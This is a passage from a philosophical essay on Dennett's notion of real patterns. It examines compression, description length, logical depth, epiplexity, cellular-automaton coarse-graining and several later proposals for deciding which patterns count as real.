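This holds because a program written for V will run on U if you put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on *x*. That constant hardly matters for a string of many millions of digits, but for a frame of 900 dots it could be larger than the whole bit map. Suñé and Martínez mention the usual remedy, which is to pick a reference machine too small to contain built-in pictures. More data also helps. Dennett thought of a frame as a window on a much larger world of data, and using the pattern to describe a million dots of bar code with 25 percent noise would save nearly 190,000 bits, which is more than almost any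 wording of the instruction would take up.

Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. That short program would then be a description of the string in fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

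Finding a short description of the data proves that they contain a pattern. But under Dennett's criterion, a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it, so failing to find a short description usually does little to show that the data have no pattern.

### A model and its exceptions

Since nobody can compute the shortest description, statisticians compare the descriptions they have. A two-part code first gives a model M and then gives whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data D exactly:

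total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the model and the corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly. A model that is too simple needs a long list of corrections, while one that is too detailed becomes as long as a bit map of the data.

Gładziejewski illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110. A model that repeats "01" eight times takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, while one that repeats "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. He counts one bit per error to keep the example simple, which gives totals of 12 and 10, so the longer model is better. But a receiver has to know where the errors are. Sending their positions as a set takes about 13 bits for ten errors and 7 bits for two, so both totals come to about 15 bits, against 16 for copying out the string.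 Repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string with no errors, but the principle can only choose among models that someone has thought of.

Suñé and Martínez describe a more general two-part code from the work of Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi. The model is a set S of which the data are a typical member, and the rest of the message specifies which member. The message's total length is K(S) + log₂ |S|, where |S| is the number of members. For frame A, S could be the set of all frames with exactly 225 exceptions to bar code. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the best code of this kind is at most a constant longer than the best description of any kind, so separating the regular part of the data from the noise need not lengthen the message by more than that constant.

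Whether Centaur, the network trained on people's choices, compresses its training data depends on what we assume the receiver already has and can compute. Recording its 10 million training choices would take about 10 million bits if each was between two options, and sending its 70 billion parameters would take far more. Even if the receiver already had the language model Centaur was built from, the sender would still have to send about 100 million new parameters. If both sides trained identical networks as the choices came in, the sender could send the training program instead of the parameters.

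### Exact copies and rough ones

So far the receiver has had to recover every dot, but people often want less. Dennett distinguished three attitudes to the noise in frame A. We may want every exception recorded. We may care how much noise there is but not where it falls, so "bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough, and frames A and C show the same pattern. Or we may ignore the noise and just say "bar code". A copy editor goes further and removes the noise by correcting misprints in a manuscript.

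An exact description of frame A takes about 764 bits, while "bar code with 25 percent noise" takes only a few dozen. Engineers make the same distinction between lossless compression, which lets you recover the original file exactly, and lossy compression, which discards some of it. Mobile phone networks use lossy compression for speech, and engineers judge it by a chosen measure of acceptable distortion.

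Some such measure is necessary because anyone can describe anything briefly by leaving out enough. "Nine hundred dots, some of them black" is shorter than any description of bar code, but it leaves out almost everything about the frame. Comparing a description with the bit map is straightforward when the copy must be exact. For a rough copy, someone also has to decide which losses matter, and Dennett let this depend on our interests.

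Attributions of belief are rough descriptions. "He ordered 500 shares" leaves out how the broker's fingers moved. Scientific patterns are often partial too. Suñé and Martínez give the example of CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the letter C is followed by G unusually often. Biologists study them as a pattern, although no one could reconstruct the genome from their locations alone.

### Jones and Brown bet on the next dot

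Dennett illustrated the question of how rough a description should be by imagining two people who look at the same data and bet on what comes next. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, such as "bar code" for the noisy frame E. Brown finds further regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise, so his pattern is much more complicated but has to allow for errors only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that his own pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich too, perhaps richer, because his method is so easy that he can place more bets.

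Dennett thought there may be no fact about which of them is right. Both patterns are real, and choosing between them depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can put into calculation. He thought scientists make such choices too, for example when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

Suppose a third of the dots in a 900-dot frame break Jones's pattern. Encoding those exceptions takes about 826 bits, while encoding the exceptions to Brown's pattern takes about 258. Brown's total description is therefore shorter if stating his pattern takes less than about 568 bits more than stating Jones's. So there is a fact about whose description of a given frame is shorter, even if both are shorter than the bit map.

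The same quantities determine how fast their money grows. Suppose each bets at even odds and always stakes the share of his money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At an error rate *p*, his money then grows by an average factor of 2^(1 − H(*p*)) per bet, which is about 6 percent for Jones and 64 percent for Brown. Jones would have to place almost nine bets for every one of Brown's to keep up. His reply is sound if his method really is that much faster, but description length does not measure running time.

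Better predictions generally allow data to be compressed further. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to what happens, a suitable code can record the outcome in about −log₂ *p* bits. A rough pattern can therefore help to encode data exactly, provided that it assigns probabilities to outcomes and the code uses more bits for the less likely ones.

Scientists often use simple and complicated patterns together. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) describes how oceanographers analyze sea height. The simplest pattern is an ellipsoid, with sea level about twenty kilometers higher at the equator than at the poles, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. Actual heights depart considerably from the ellipsoid. Some of those departures form their own pattern, since uneven mass inside the Earth makes the sea around Iceland some 150 meters higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents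 and winds add smaller and more complicated patterns, but finding these is no reason to call the ellipsoid an illusion.

McAllister also objects to using compression to decide which patterns reveal something in the world. How well a pattern compresses a dataset depends partly on the noise, which may have unrelated causes. A process could leave the same trace in two experiments, yet that trace could provide the best compression in only one of them. For example, the same printing rule saves hundreds of bits in dot frame D and none in frame F. Compression can show that a regularity stands out in certain data, but a regular process may have been at work even when compression fails.

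### Do scientific models compress low-level data?

To extend his account from dots to beliefs, Dennett needed high-level descriptions in general to work like the description of a frame of dots. He had noticed that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, and took them to be compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behavior. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) argued that how data scientists work in practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

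Boyle's law states that, at a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. The law can compress a table of a thousand pressure and volume readings from a gas in a cylinder, because you can send the volumes, the law and some small corrections in place of the full table. The law is also much shorter than a record of where every molecule was, but it doesn't compress that record, because nobody could recover the molecules' positions from it.

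The dot frames hide this difference, because bar code and the bit map both describe the colors of the same 900 dots. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, also thinks that simple computational examples can mislead. They have one privileged bottom level that fixes everything else, whereas scientists identify real objects by combining data from different sources and scales. He still thinks that scientific models often compress data "one way or another", as Kepler's three laws do for the positions of the planets.

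Millhouse's objection does not affect the mathematics of the frames or a more modest claim about beliefs. If the data are a record of people's actions, such as which shares they order or which chess moves they make, then a description of what they believe and want may well shorten that record. Anyone could check this by counting bits, given an agreed list of possible actions and an agreed way to turn beliefs into probabilities. In the University of Arizona interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse still presents information theory as a way to understand how we can learn about reality from idealized models.

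The stronger claim, that beliefs compress the physics of the body, is harder to defend. Knowing that a broker will order 500 shares rules out most of what his body might do next, so it could save some bits in an exact physical description. But the receiver would need to know which movements count as placing that order. That takes a dictionary connecting actions with movements, and its length has to be added to the model's. Over many predictions about many people, a long dictionary might save more bits than it adds, but nobody has written one or estimated its length.

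## Savings in computation: the Game of Life and irreducible processes

Nobody can write out the physics of a stockbroker, so Dennett turned to an artificial world whose physics fits in a few lines. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time advances in steps, and a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on:

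- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next step.

In the Game of Life, you set up a starting grid and watch how it changes. Dennett pointed out that the physical stance works perfectly here, because the game has no noise or hidden variables, so anyone who knows the current grid can work out the next one exactly.

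Some arrangements of cells behave in ways that are easy to describe. Four cells in a square never change, and three in a row switch between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape and returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider on collision and then return to its own shape.

Gliders aren't part of Conway's rule, and no cell ever moves. But someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 steps by counting 100 cells along the diagonal. Dennett compared this kind of prediction to the design stance. It is riskier than applying the rule, because stray cells in the glider's path can break it up.

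### A chess player made of gliders

Mathematicians have proved that parts like these are enough to build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Streams of gliders can serve as its tape. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, a screen showing the pattern would have to be three kilometers across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

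Dennett imagined a pattern like this playing chess against itself. An observer who guessed what it was doing could follow the program's symbols and states instead of tracking gliders. Better still, the observer could take the intentional stance and look for good chess moves. Both methods require a key that matches streams of gliders to symbols or moves. They can fail, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine mid-game.

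Dennett described the saving as the difference between working out White's likely move in your head and calculating "a few trillion pixels through a few hundred thousand generations". Three trillion cells over 300,000 generations would require about 10¹⁸ cell updates, or about ten days on a computer that made a trillion updates per second. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so ruling out ninety percent of them leaves three or four.

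Dennett probably underestimated the number of steps. A cell responds only to adjacent cells, so no signal in Life can travel faster than one cell per step. A signal would need at least three million steps to cross a machine three million cells wide, and a glider would need twelve million. But a program can avoid some of the work by storing what happens to common blocks of cells and reusing the results.

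The intentional stance also predicts less than the full calculation, giving only a few likely chess moves instead of the state of every cell. Even if you need a chess program to find those moves, running one directly takes far less computation than simulating a computer made of gliders.

### What the intentional description saves

Dennett's test for a real pattern compares a description with the bit map. A bit map of the chess machine's whole history, with one bit per cell at each step, would take about 10¹⁸ bits. The starting grid takes at most three trillion bits, and Conway's rule takes 18, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbors. Together with the number of steps, these determine the whole history. This description doesn't mention chess, but it contains no errors and is about 300,000 times shorter than the bit map.

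If the receiver already has the starting grid, almost nothing is left to send:

K(grid at step *t* | starting grid, *t*) ≤ *c*

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the vertical bar means "given", and *c* is the length of a short program that applies Conway's rule. A description in terms of beliefs and goals can't shorten this by more than a few bits.

The intentional description saves running time and starting information. To predict the next move, you need the position on the chessboard, which takes fewer than 300 bits, rather than the state of trillions of cells. You also need the rules of chess and the key to the glider streams, but you can reuse them for every move.

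Knowing about chess saves bits if the data are only the moves and the receiver doesn't have the grid. Narrowing the choice to a tenth of the legal moves saves about three bits per move, as long as the list includes the move played. But a receiver with the grid and unlimited time gains nothing from knowing about chess. Nozick's Martians, who could predict people by physics alone, are in the same position. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it leaves out the main advantage the intentional stance gives people.

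### Measures that count running time

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett wanted to measure how organized something is. Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable for this because it is highest for random strings, such as records of coin tosses. Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps a string's shortest program takes to produce it.

A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a short loop produces it quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep. The obvious short program for them has to compute the first million digits first, though nobody has proved that there is no quick alternative.

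A string can have many programs, and one slightly longer than the shortest may be much faster. Bennett therefore considered all of them. Suppose we feed random bits to a universal computer as its program. P(*x*) is the probability that it outputs *x* and halts, and P*ₜ*(*x*) is the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* steps deep, with *b* bits of confidence, if

P*ₜ*(*x*) / P(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ

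With ten bits of confidence, less than a thousandth of the probability of producing *x* comes from programs that finish within *t* steps.

Something's logical depth can be much less than the time it took to form, because a computer may be able to take shortcuts. Bennett's example is an old rock, which is not deep if a computer could quickly simulate its aging. The moves of the Life chess player probably have a depth far below 10¹⁸ cell updates, because an ordinary computer could run the same chess program directly. James Ladyman and Don Ross later used logical depth in their account of real patterns.

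Another approach is to use time-bounded complexity, which for a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within a given number of steps. A pseudorandom generator quickly turns a short seed into a long, random-looking string. Because a short, fast program can produce this string, its time-bounded complexity is low, even though an observer without the seed may be unable to predict any of it. The noise in Dennett's frame F came from a pseudorandom generator.

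Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, addressed this by separating the structure that a limited observer can find from what still looks random to that observer. They used a two-part code, as in the minimum description length principle, but allowed only models that run within a time limit *T*. For random data X, the best model P* is the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

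The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy of X is the second term calculated for P*.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating string has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer whose running time grows no faster than some power of the data's length. Cryptographers believe that secure generators exist but have not proved it. An ordinary random-number subroutine like Dennett's may be much easier to crack.

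### When a faster method needs a longer description

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than Life. Each is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, and a rule sets the next color for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

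The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, predicting its output no better than chance. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, where the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the rule doesn't explain the difference.

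In a second experiment on rule 54, one kind of network predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step network became the better model and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had learned the short rule and was running it, while the direct network had needed to learn about moving patterns and their collisions.

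So an observer with less computing power may need a longer description. In Life, anyone who can't run the rule for a million steps has to learn about gliders, eaters and what happens when they meet, which takes far more than 18 bits to describe. With unlimited time, a chess player could find the best move from the rules alone, but a player with limited time needs to know what a rook is worth. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from its rules by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method are short, but the trained network takes up megabytes.

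In Dennett's dot frames, a better description used fewer bits. In these cases, a high-level description can be useful even if it uses more bits than the underlying rule, because the extra length saves running time. The same could be true of folk psychology, if the laws governing the body are simpler than the knowledge people use to predict one another. Finzi and colleagues caution that extra computing power rarely reveals a simpler rule, and they expect it to reveal more structure in natural data.

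### Computational irreducibility

Some processes may be computationally irreducible. Even someone who knows the rule and the exact starting state can't find the outcome of such a process without going through almost as many steps as the process itself. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram contrasted these processes with systems such as an idealized planet, whose position at any future time can be calculated from a formula.

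Wolfram's argument starts from universal systems, which can imitate any other computation. If a predictor could always outrun a universal system, that system could imitate the predictor and so outrun itself. Wolfram concluded that no predictor can systematically outrun a universal system, but his argument doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular starting states. The Game of Life is universal, for example, yet it takes no work to predict a grid that contains only a motionless square.

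Irreducibility is hard to define precisely because a computation can differ from a system's own steps without being a real shortcut. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) considers a system whose hundredth state you can reach only through 99 steps that differ slightly from the system's own. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a formal definition that allows for such variations, and proves that no computation can reach a given state of an irreducible system faster than simulation does.

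Proving that a particular system meets such a definition is another matter. The elementary automaton Rule 110 is known to be universal, but *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) still listed it among the cases for which a proof of irreducibility was hoped for.

Wolfram thought irreducibility was common in nature and concluded that there could be "no easy theory for almost any behavior that seems to us complex". If he was right, it may seem puzzling that anyone can predict the chess player in Life, let alone another person.

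### Coarse-grained rules for complex automata

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that scientists rarely want to know a system's exact state. They looked for coarse-grained versions of the 256 elementary automata, which use fewer, larger-scale variables and discard the remaining detail. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a fuller account.

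Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and chooses a projection, which is a rule that turns each block into a single coarse cell. They then look for a new automaton that predicts the coarse cells without using the discarded details. For every possible starting row, running the original for *N* steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and running the new automaton for one step:

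P(*N* steps of A from *a*) = one step of B from P(*a*)

Here A is the original automaton, B is the coarse one, P is the projection and *a* is the starting row. The coarse-graining fails if two rows have the same projection but lead to different coarse results. Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed no errors and excluded projections that turn every block into the same coarse cell.

They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Rule 30 is also the one on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress. Neither result proves that rule 30 has no usable large-scale pattern. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so a failure to find a coarse-graining doesn't mean that a system is complex.

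| Original automaton | What the coarse description records | How the coarse automaton behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, which looks random | Whether three adjacent cells are all black | Black regions shrink steadily (rule 128) |
| Rule 184, a simple model of traffic | Whether two stretches of road hold no cars, one car or two | Traffic jams form and clear |
| Rule 110, which is universal | Whether five cells have the pattern 01010 | Everything turns white after one step (rule 0) |
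| A universal automaton by Albert and Culik | Which of four states a pair of cells is in | Every coarse cell stays the same |

The count of 240 includes some uninformative cases. The coarse version of rule 110 in the table works only because rule 110 never produces 01010, so a block with that pattern can occur only at the start. Predicting that it will not appear again is correct but about as uninformative as predicting that Dennett's lectern will stay where it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld called this result trivial. The last case in the table is more informative because the coarse automaton tracks three kinds of lasting structure, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had to fill in missing parts of the original rule.

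They also used "irreducible" loosely, treating it as equivalent to "undecidable", which means that no algorithm can answer every question about the system's long-run behavior. Rule 110 is undecidable, but they did not know whether rule 146 was.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, many of which lead to rule 0 or to its all-black counterpart, rule 255. Rule 54 has a coarse-graining of this kind, which keeps none of the moving patterns that interested Finzi and colleagues. Song and Grochow found no coarse-graining for 20 rules, including Israeli and Goldenfeld's 16, and left open whether those 16 have one at a larger scale.

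### What the coarse description throws away

Some of the details that a coarse description can discard make no lasting difference to the original automaton. In rule 146, for example, some pairs of six-cell blocks can be swapped with only brief effects. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details irrelevant, and removing them leaves a system whose long-run behavior is as complex as before.

Other details affect the original system but not the coarse variables. In rule 146, changing one cell can alter the later pattern over an ever wider area, but if the change doesn't create or destroy a block of three black cells, the coarse history stays the same. Removing these details can turn a complicated system into a simple one, because the coarse description leaves out differences that spread through the original.

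About a third of the elementary rules can be reduced to another two-color automaton using blocks of two cells, which is surprising because a projection has to work for every starting row. For randomly chosen four-color automata, the figure is about one in 16 million. Israeli and Goldenfeld think the difference arises because the same eight-bit rule generates the behavior of blocks of any size. The table for four-cell blocks takes 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate it from those eight. They conjectured that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, and supported this with numerical experiments rather than a proof.

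### Which questions have cheap answers

Rule 146 shows how large the saving can be. Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. A particular block of three will therefore be black after 3,000 steps only if the 6,003 cells centered on it are all black at the start. Checking those cells replaces a simulation of about nine million cell updates. If the starting colors were chosen by coin toss, the block will almost certainly not be all black, and you will usually find a white cell that settles the question after checking only a few. Predicting the exact pattern of black and white after 3,000 steps may still require a full simulation.

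A question can take little computation to answer if the answer depends only on large-scale variables that follow a simple rule of their own. The system determines which sets of variables work, and we choose among them according to what we want to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore concluded that coarse descriptions are partly objective and partly subjective, which is close to Dennett's view of patterns.

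Dennett's chess player doesn't meet the strict standard of an exact coarse-graining. The coarse description works only for the tiny share of starting grids that contain a working chess computer, and it fails if a stray glider hits the wrong part of that computer. It can also predict the wrong move, since the program may not choose a good one. The intentional stance can therefore work where an exact coarse-graining fails, but someone has to check how often its predictions are right.

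Questions about averages can also take little computation to answer. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until nobody can predict the exact state, but Finzi and colleagues note that a limited observer can still learn how likely the system is to be in each region. By contrast, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary Life pattern will eventually die out, because a pattern can contain a computer, and the answer may depend on whether that computer's program ever stops.

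In chess, the winner can be easier to predict than the exact position. Even if you can narrow each move to three candidates, more than three billion continuations remain after ten moves by each side, so you have little hope of predicting the exact position. But if White is a queen ahead and both sides run the same competent program, you can predict that White will probably win without knowing the moves in between.

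## Which patterns deserve to be called real

Under Dennett's 1991 test, a description picks out a real pattern in some data if it is shorter than the bit map, which lists the data entry by entry. This test is easy to pass. If someone records the position of a lectern once a minute for a year and it never moves, the bit map has 525,600 identical entries. The first entry and the sentence "it wants to stay where it is" can replace the whole list, so the lectern's desire counts as a real pattern. Dennett had dismissed this desire in 1981 because it gave us no predictive power we lacked before, but the 1991 test doesn't require new predictive power.

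The dot frames show that Dennett's test counts a very large number of patterns as real. The bar code pattern describes frame D, which has 1 percent noise, in about 107 bits instead of 900. Changing the color of any twenty dots in the pattern usually makes it fit the frame worse, but the altered pattern still describes the frame in fewer than 400 bits. There are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the twenty dots, and each gives a pattern that is real by Dennett's test.

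Dennett accepted that several patterns in the same data can be real, but these are only distorted copies of one pattern. Philosophers have since proposed stricter tests for whether a pattern is real. Several of them continue the argument in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (MIT Press, 2026), edited by Tyler Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Don Ross. Millhouse told the University of Arizona that Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could.

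### No simpler pattern may do the same job

Ladyman and Ross give a stricter definition in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), meant to cover everything the sciences describe, including electrons and chairs. A real pattern must be projectible, which means that it supports predictions about data nobody has seen yet. It must also encode information about some data more compactly than the bit map does, and the same data must not be calculable from a simpler real pattern.

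In their terms, *x* projects *y* if you can calculate *y* from *x*. The present positions and velocities of the planets project where Mars will be next year, using the law of gravity. The law is projectible because it works for many starting positions that nobody has observed. Ladyman and Ross required many cases to exclude a machine that merely stores one input and the matching output. Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, since someone could join all the inputs into one long input and all the outputs into one long output. They prefer to require that the calculation use a very short program.

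Ladyman and Ross measured simplicity by logical depth, which counts computing steps, and they considered only rival descriptions that a physically possible device could use. Under this definition, Nozick's Martians, who predict human behavior from physics, give little reason to deny that beliefs are real patterns. Their physics would make beliefs redundant only if it gave the same predictions more simply, but it takes vastly more steps.

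The definition also excludes the lectern's desire. "It stays where people put it" gives the same record and assumes less.

### A pattern that is half junk

Suñé and Martínez found that the definition still admits patterns it was supposed to exclude. They restated it using Kolmogorov complexity, the more usual measure, with K(D|P) again meaning the complexity of D given P. In their version, leaving projectibility aside, P is real if there is a dataset D such that

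K(D|P) < K(D), and no Q has both K(Q) < K(P) and K(D|Q) = 0

So P must make D easier to describe, and nothing simpler than P may be enough to reproduce the whole of D.

Their counterexample uses a random string A of 600 megabytes (MB), made up of three 200 MB parts called A1, A2 and A3. The dataset D is two copies of A in a row, or 1,200 MB. Its shortest description is about 600 MB, since a program has to contain A once and can then repeat it. Q is A1 followed by 200 MB of random digits unrelated to D.

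| String | Length | What a program still needs to produce D | Real under the restated definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | Almost nothing | Yes |
| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB | Yes |
| Q | 400 MB | 400 MB | Yes |

Q passes the test even though it is twice as long as A1 and no more useful. It carries information about D, and no string shorter than 400 MB can reproduce D, because doing so takes about 600 MB. Any string that carries information about a dataset and is shorter than the dataset's shortest full description will pass, however much junk it contains.

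The same thing happens with the dots. The restated definition excludes the bar codes with twenty altered dots, because each takes about 170 bits to state and 107 bits are enough for all of frame D. But it doesn't exclude a bar code with one altered dot, which takes only about 45 bits. The same would happen with beliefs. Suppose we say a stockbroker wants 500 shares of General Motors and thinks his left shoe is older than his right. The wish helps predict what he will do. The combined description still passes even though his opinion about shoes never affects anything, because no shorter description predicts everything he does.

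An obvious remedy is to discard the longer of any two patterns that carry information about the same data. This would remove Q, but it would also discard A1 in favor of the first half of A2, although they describe different parts of D. What matters is whether two patterns carry the same items of information, and Suñé and Martínez note that information theorists have no general method for working that out. They found a way around the problem. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a pattern P such that

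K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

The equation means that someone who already has P saves nothing by also receiving Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it isn't dispensable. Q is dispensable given A1, the spoiled copies of bar code are dispensable given plain bar code, and the broker's wish combined with the shoes is dispensable given the wish alone.

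### What the repair leaves open

The repaired definition also has a gap. If we record a million coin tosses and copy out the first thousand, the copy carries information about the record, and nothing simpler carries the same information. The formula therefore counts the copy as a real pattern, even though the record is random. Suñé and Martínez reserve "pattern" for whatever makes data compressible, which excludes the copy, but their formula doesn't include this restriction. Ladyman and Ross's projectibility requirement would exclude the copy, because a thousand old tosses can't be used to predict new ones.

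Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can make a chosen string real by constructing a dataset for it, for example by writing a random string twice and calling the result data. They conclude that such definitions are interesting only when the datasets come from actual research, but leave open what counts as a proper dataset. This question matters for beliefs because somebody has to decide which of a person's movements to record and whether to record them as movements or as actions.

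Suñé and Martínez's choice of Kolmogorov complexity also has a drawback. In the Game of Life, Conway's rule takes 18 bits and implies every fact about how gliders move and collide. For someone who has the rule, a manual on gliders barely shortens a record of the whole grid, so it is dispensable for that purpose even if it saves years of computing. A description of a chess player is different, because the rule doesn't imply that a particular grid contains one. Suñé and Martínez say that their definition also works with a version of logical depth, which seems the better choice for gliders.

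### Charging for the interpretation

Unlike the strings in these examples, a brain or a computer needs interpreting. Someone has to say which physical states count as which states of the model. Millhouse argued in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that a test of whether a pattern is real should take the complexity of this mapping into account. According to a Santa Fe Institute article's summary of his proposal, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. One can measure this complexity by the length of a program that carries out the mapping.

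A wall clock can be read as playing brilliant chess if a table matches each minute to a move from a grandmaster's game, so that 12:01 means the opening move, 12:02 the reply, and so on. With about thirty legal moves in each position, the table needs about five bits per move, or 400 bits for a game of eighty moves, which is as much as it takes to write down the game. The table also has to grow with every move and is useless for the next game. The key to the glider streams in Dennett's Life computer may be far longer, but it stays the same length however many games the computer plays.

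Geometry Matters quotes Millhouse on what keeps a mapping simple. Physical states that stand for the same model state should resemble one another and differ from those that stand for anything else. A memory chip meets this condition because any voltage above a certain level counts as 1 and any voltage below it counts as 0. The clock doesn't meet it, because nothing about 12:01 and 12:02 corresponds to the difference between the two chess moves.

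The Santa Fe Institute article illustrates the danger with a dead salmon. Researchers put it in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective, which they published as a warning against reading too much into such data. The example is imperfect because the false signal came from testing many points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. But choosing the few points that seemed to respond is also part of the interpretation, so the bits needed to specify those points count toward its length.

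Millhouse's proposal gives degrees of reality rather than a dividing line between real and unreal patterns. Like other measures of description length, it also depends on the reference machine, since a machine with the chess table built in would need only a short program to read the clock. Choosing a very small machine reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, compares the remaining dependence to that of velocity. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but once we specify the frame, the car has a definite speed.

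### Fluids as a model for beliefs

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024), the philosopher of physics David Wallace emphasizes theories rather than bits. He considers a sealed box of water. Describing the water as atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for the positions and velocities, which obey Newton's laws. Describing it as a fluid takes only a few quantities that vary smoothly across the box, such as density and temperature, and these obey the Navier–Stokes equations. The atomic theory has no term for a fluid, which raises the question of whether there is one in the box.

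Wallace rejects the view that a fluid is simply all its atoms taken together, because the atoms are separate points in empty space while the fluid is continuous, and because physicists don't derive the fluid equations by adding atoms up. If fluids are convenient fictions because they aren't fundamental, then so is every object that a confirmed theory has ever described. Atoms aren't fundamental either, and physicists expect even space and time to emerge from something more fundamental.

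Wallace therefore treats the fluid as a pattern in the behavior of the atoms. He applies what he calls Dennett's criterion, under which such a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. Physicists already work this way when they treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of particles called phonons. The criterion can count a great deal as real, and Wallace has also used it to argue for the reality of the many worlds in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics.

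He sees a difficulty with his own criterion: the word "real" seems to add nothing. A scientist who uses fluid dynamics and calls fluids real does nothing differently from one who uses it without calling them real. He responds by giving the mathematics priority. In his view, it is a mathematical fact, independent of anyone's convenience, that some large-scale features of the atoms approximately follow laws of their own. Convenience affects only how we describe those laws. "There are fluids" is true because the most helpful description of them in ordinary language mentions fluids.

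### Every dataset contains every pattern

McAllister argues that none of these tests can work, because data don't contain some patterns and lack others. Any dataset E is the sum of any pattern A you like and a remainder:

E(*x*) = A(*x*) + R(*x*)

The data 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 can be split into the rising pattern 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 plus the remainder 2, −1, 1, −3, 0, or into the falling pattern 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 plus the remainder −2, −3, 1, −1, 4. Scientists call the remainder noise, but there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one split to another.

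Anyone who thinks that only some patterns correspond to structures in the world must say how those patterns differ from the rest. McAllister draws a comparison with nineteenth-century physics, when some physicists distinguished two kinds of electromagnetic induction, depending on whether the magnet or the conductor was moving through the ether. Einstein noted that the measurements looked the same either way and dropped the distinction. McAllister thinks we should likewise drop the distinction between real and bogus patterns unless someone finds a difference in the data.

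He sets two rules for a test of which patterns are real. The test may not presuppose that the world contains any particular structure, since that is what we are trying to find out. It also may not depend on our choices, such as a decision to accept only patterns with less than 10 percent noise. He finds no test that meets both rules, so he concludes that all patterns are real.

McAllister also argues that because the world causes the whole of every dataset, something in the world must cause each component, including whatever we dismiss as noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight once ignored the dark lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds to its spectrum. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same records to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. In an earlier paper, *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), McAllister made the stronger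 claim that the world must show all possible structures.

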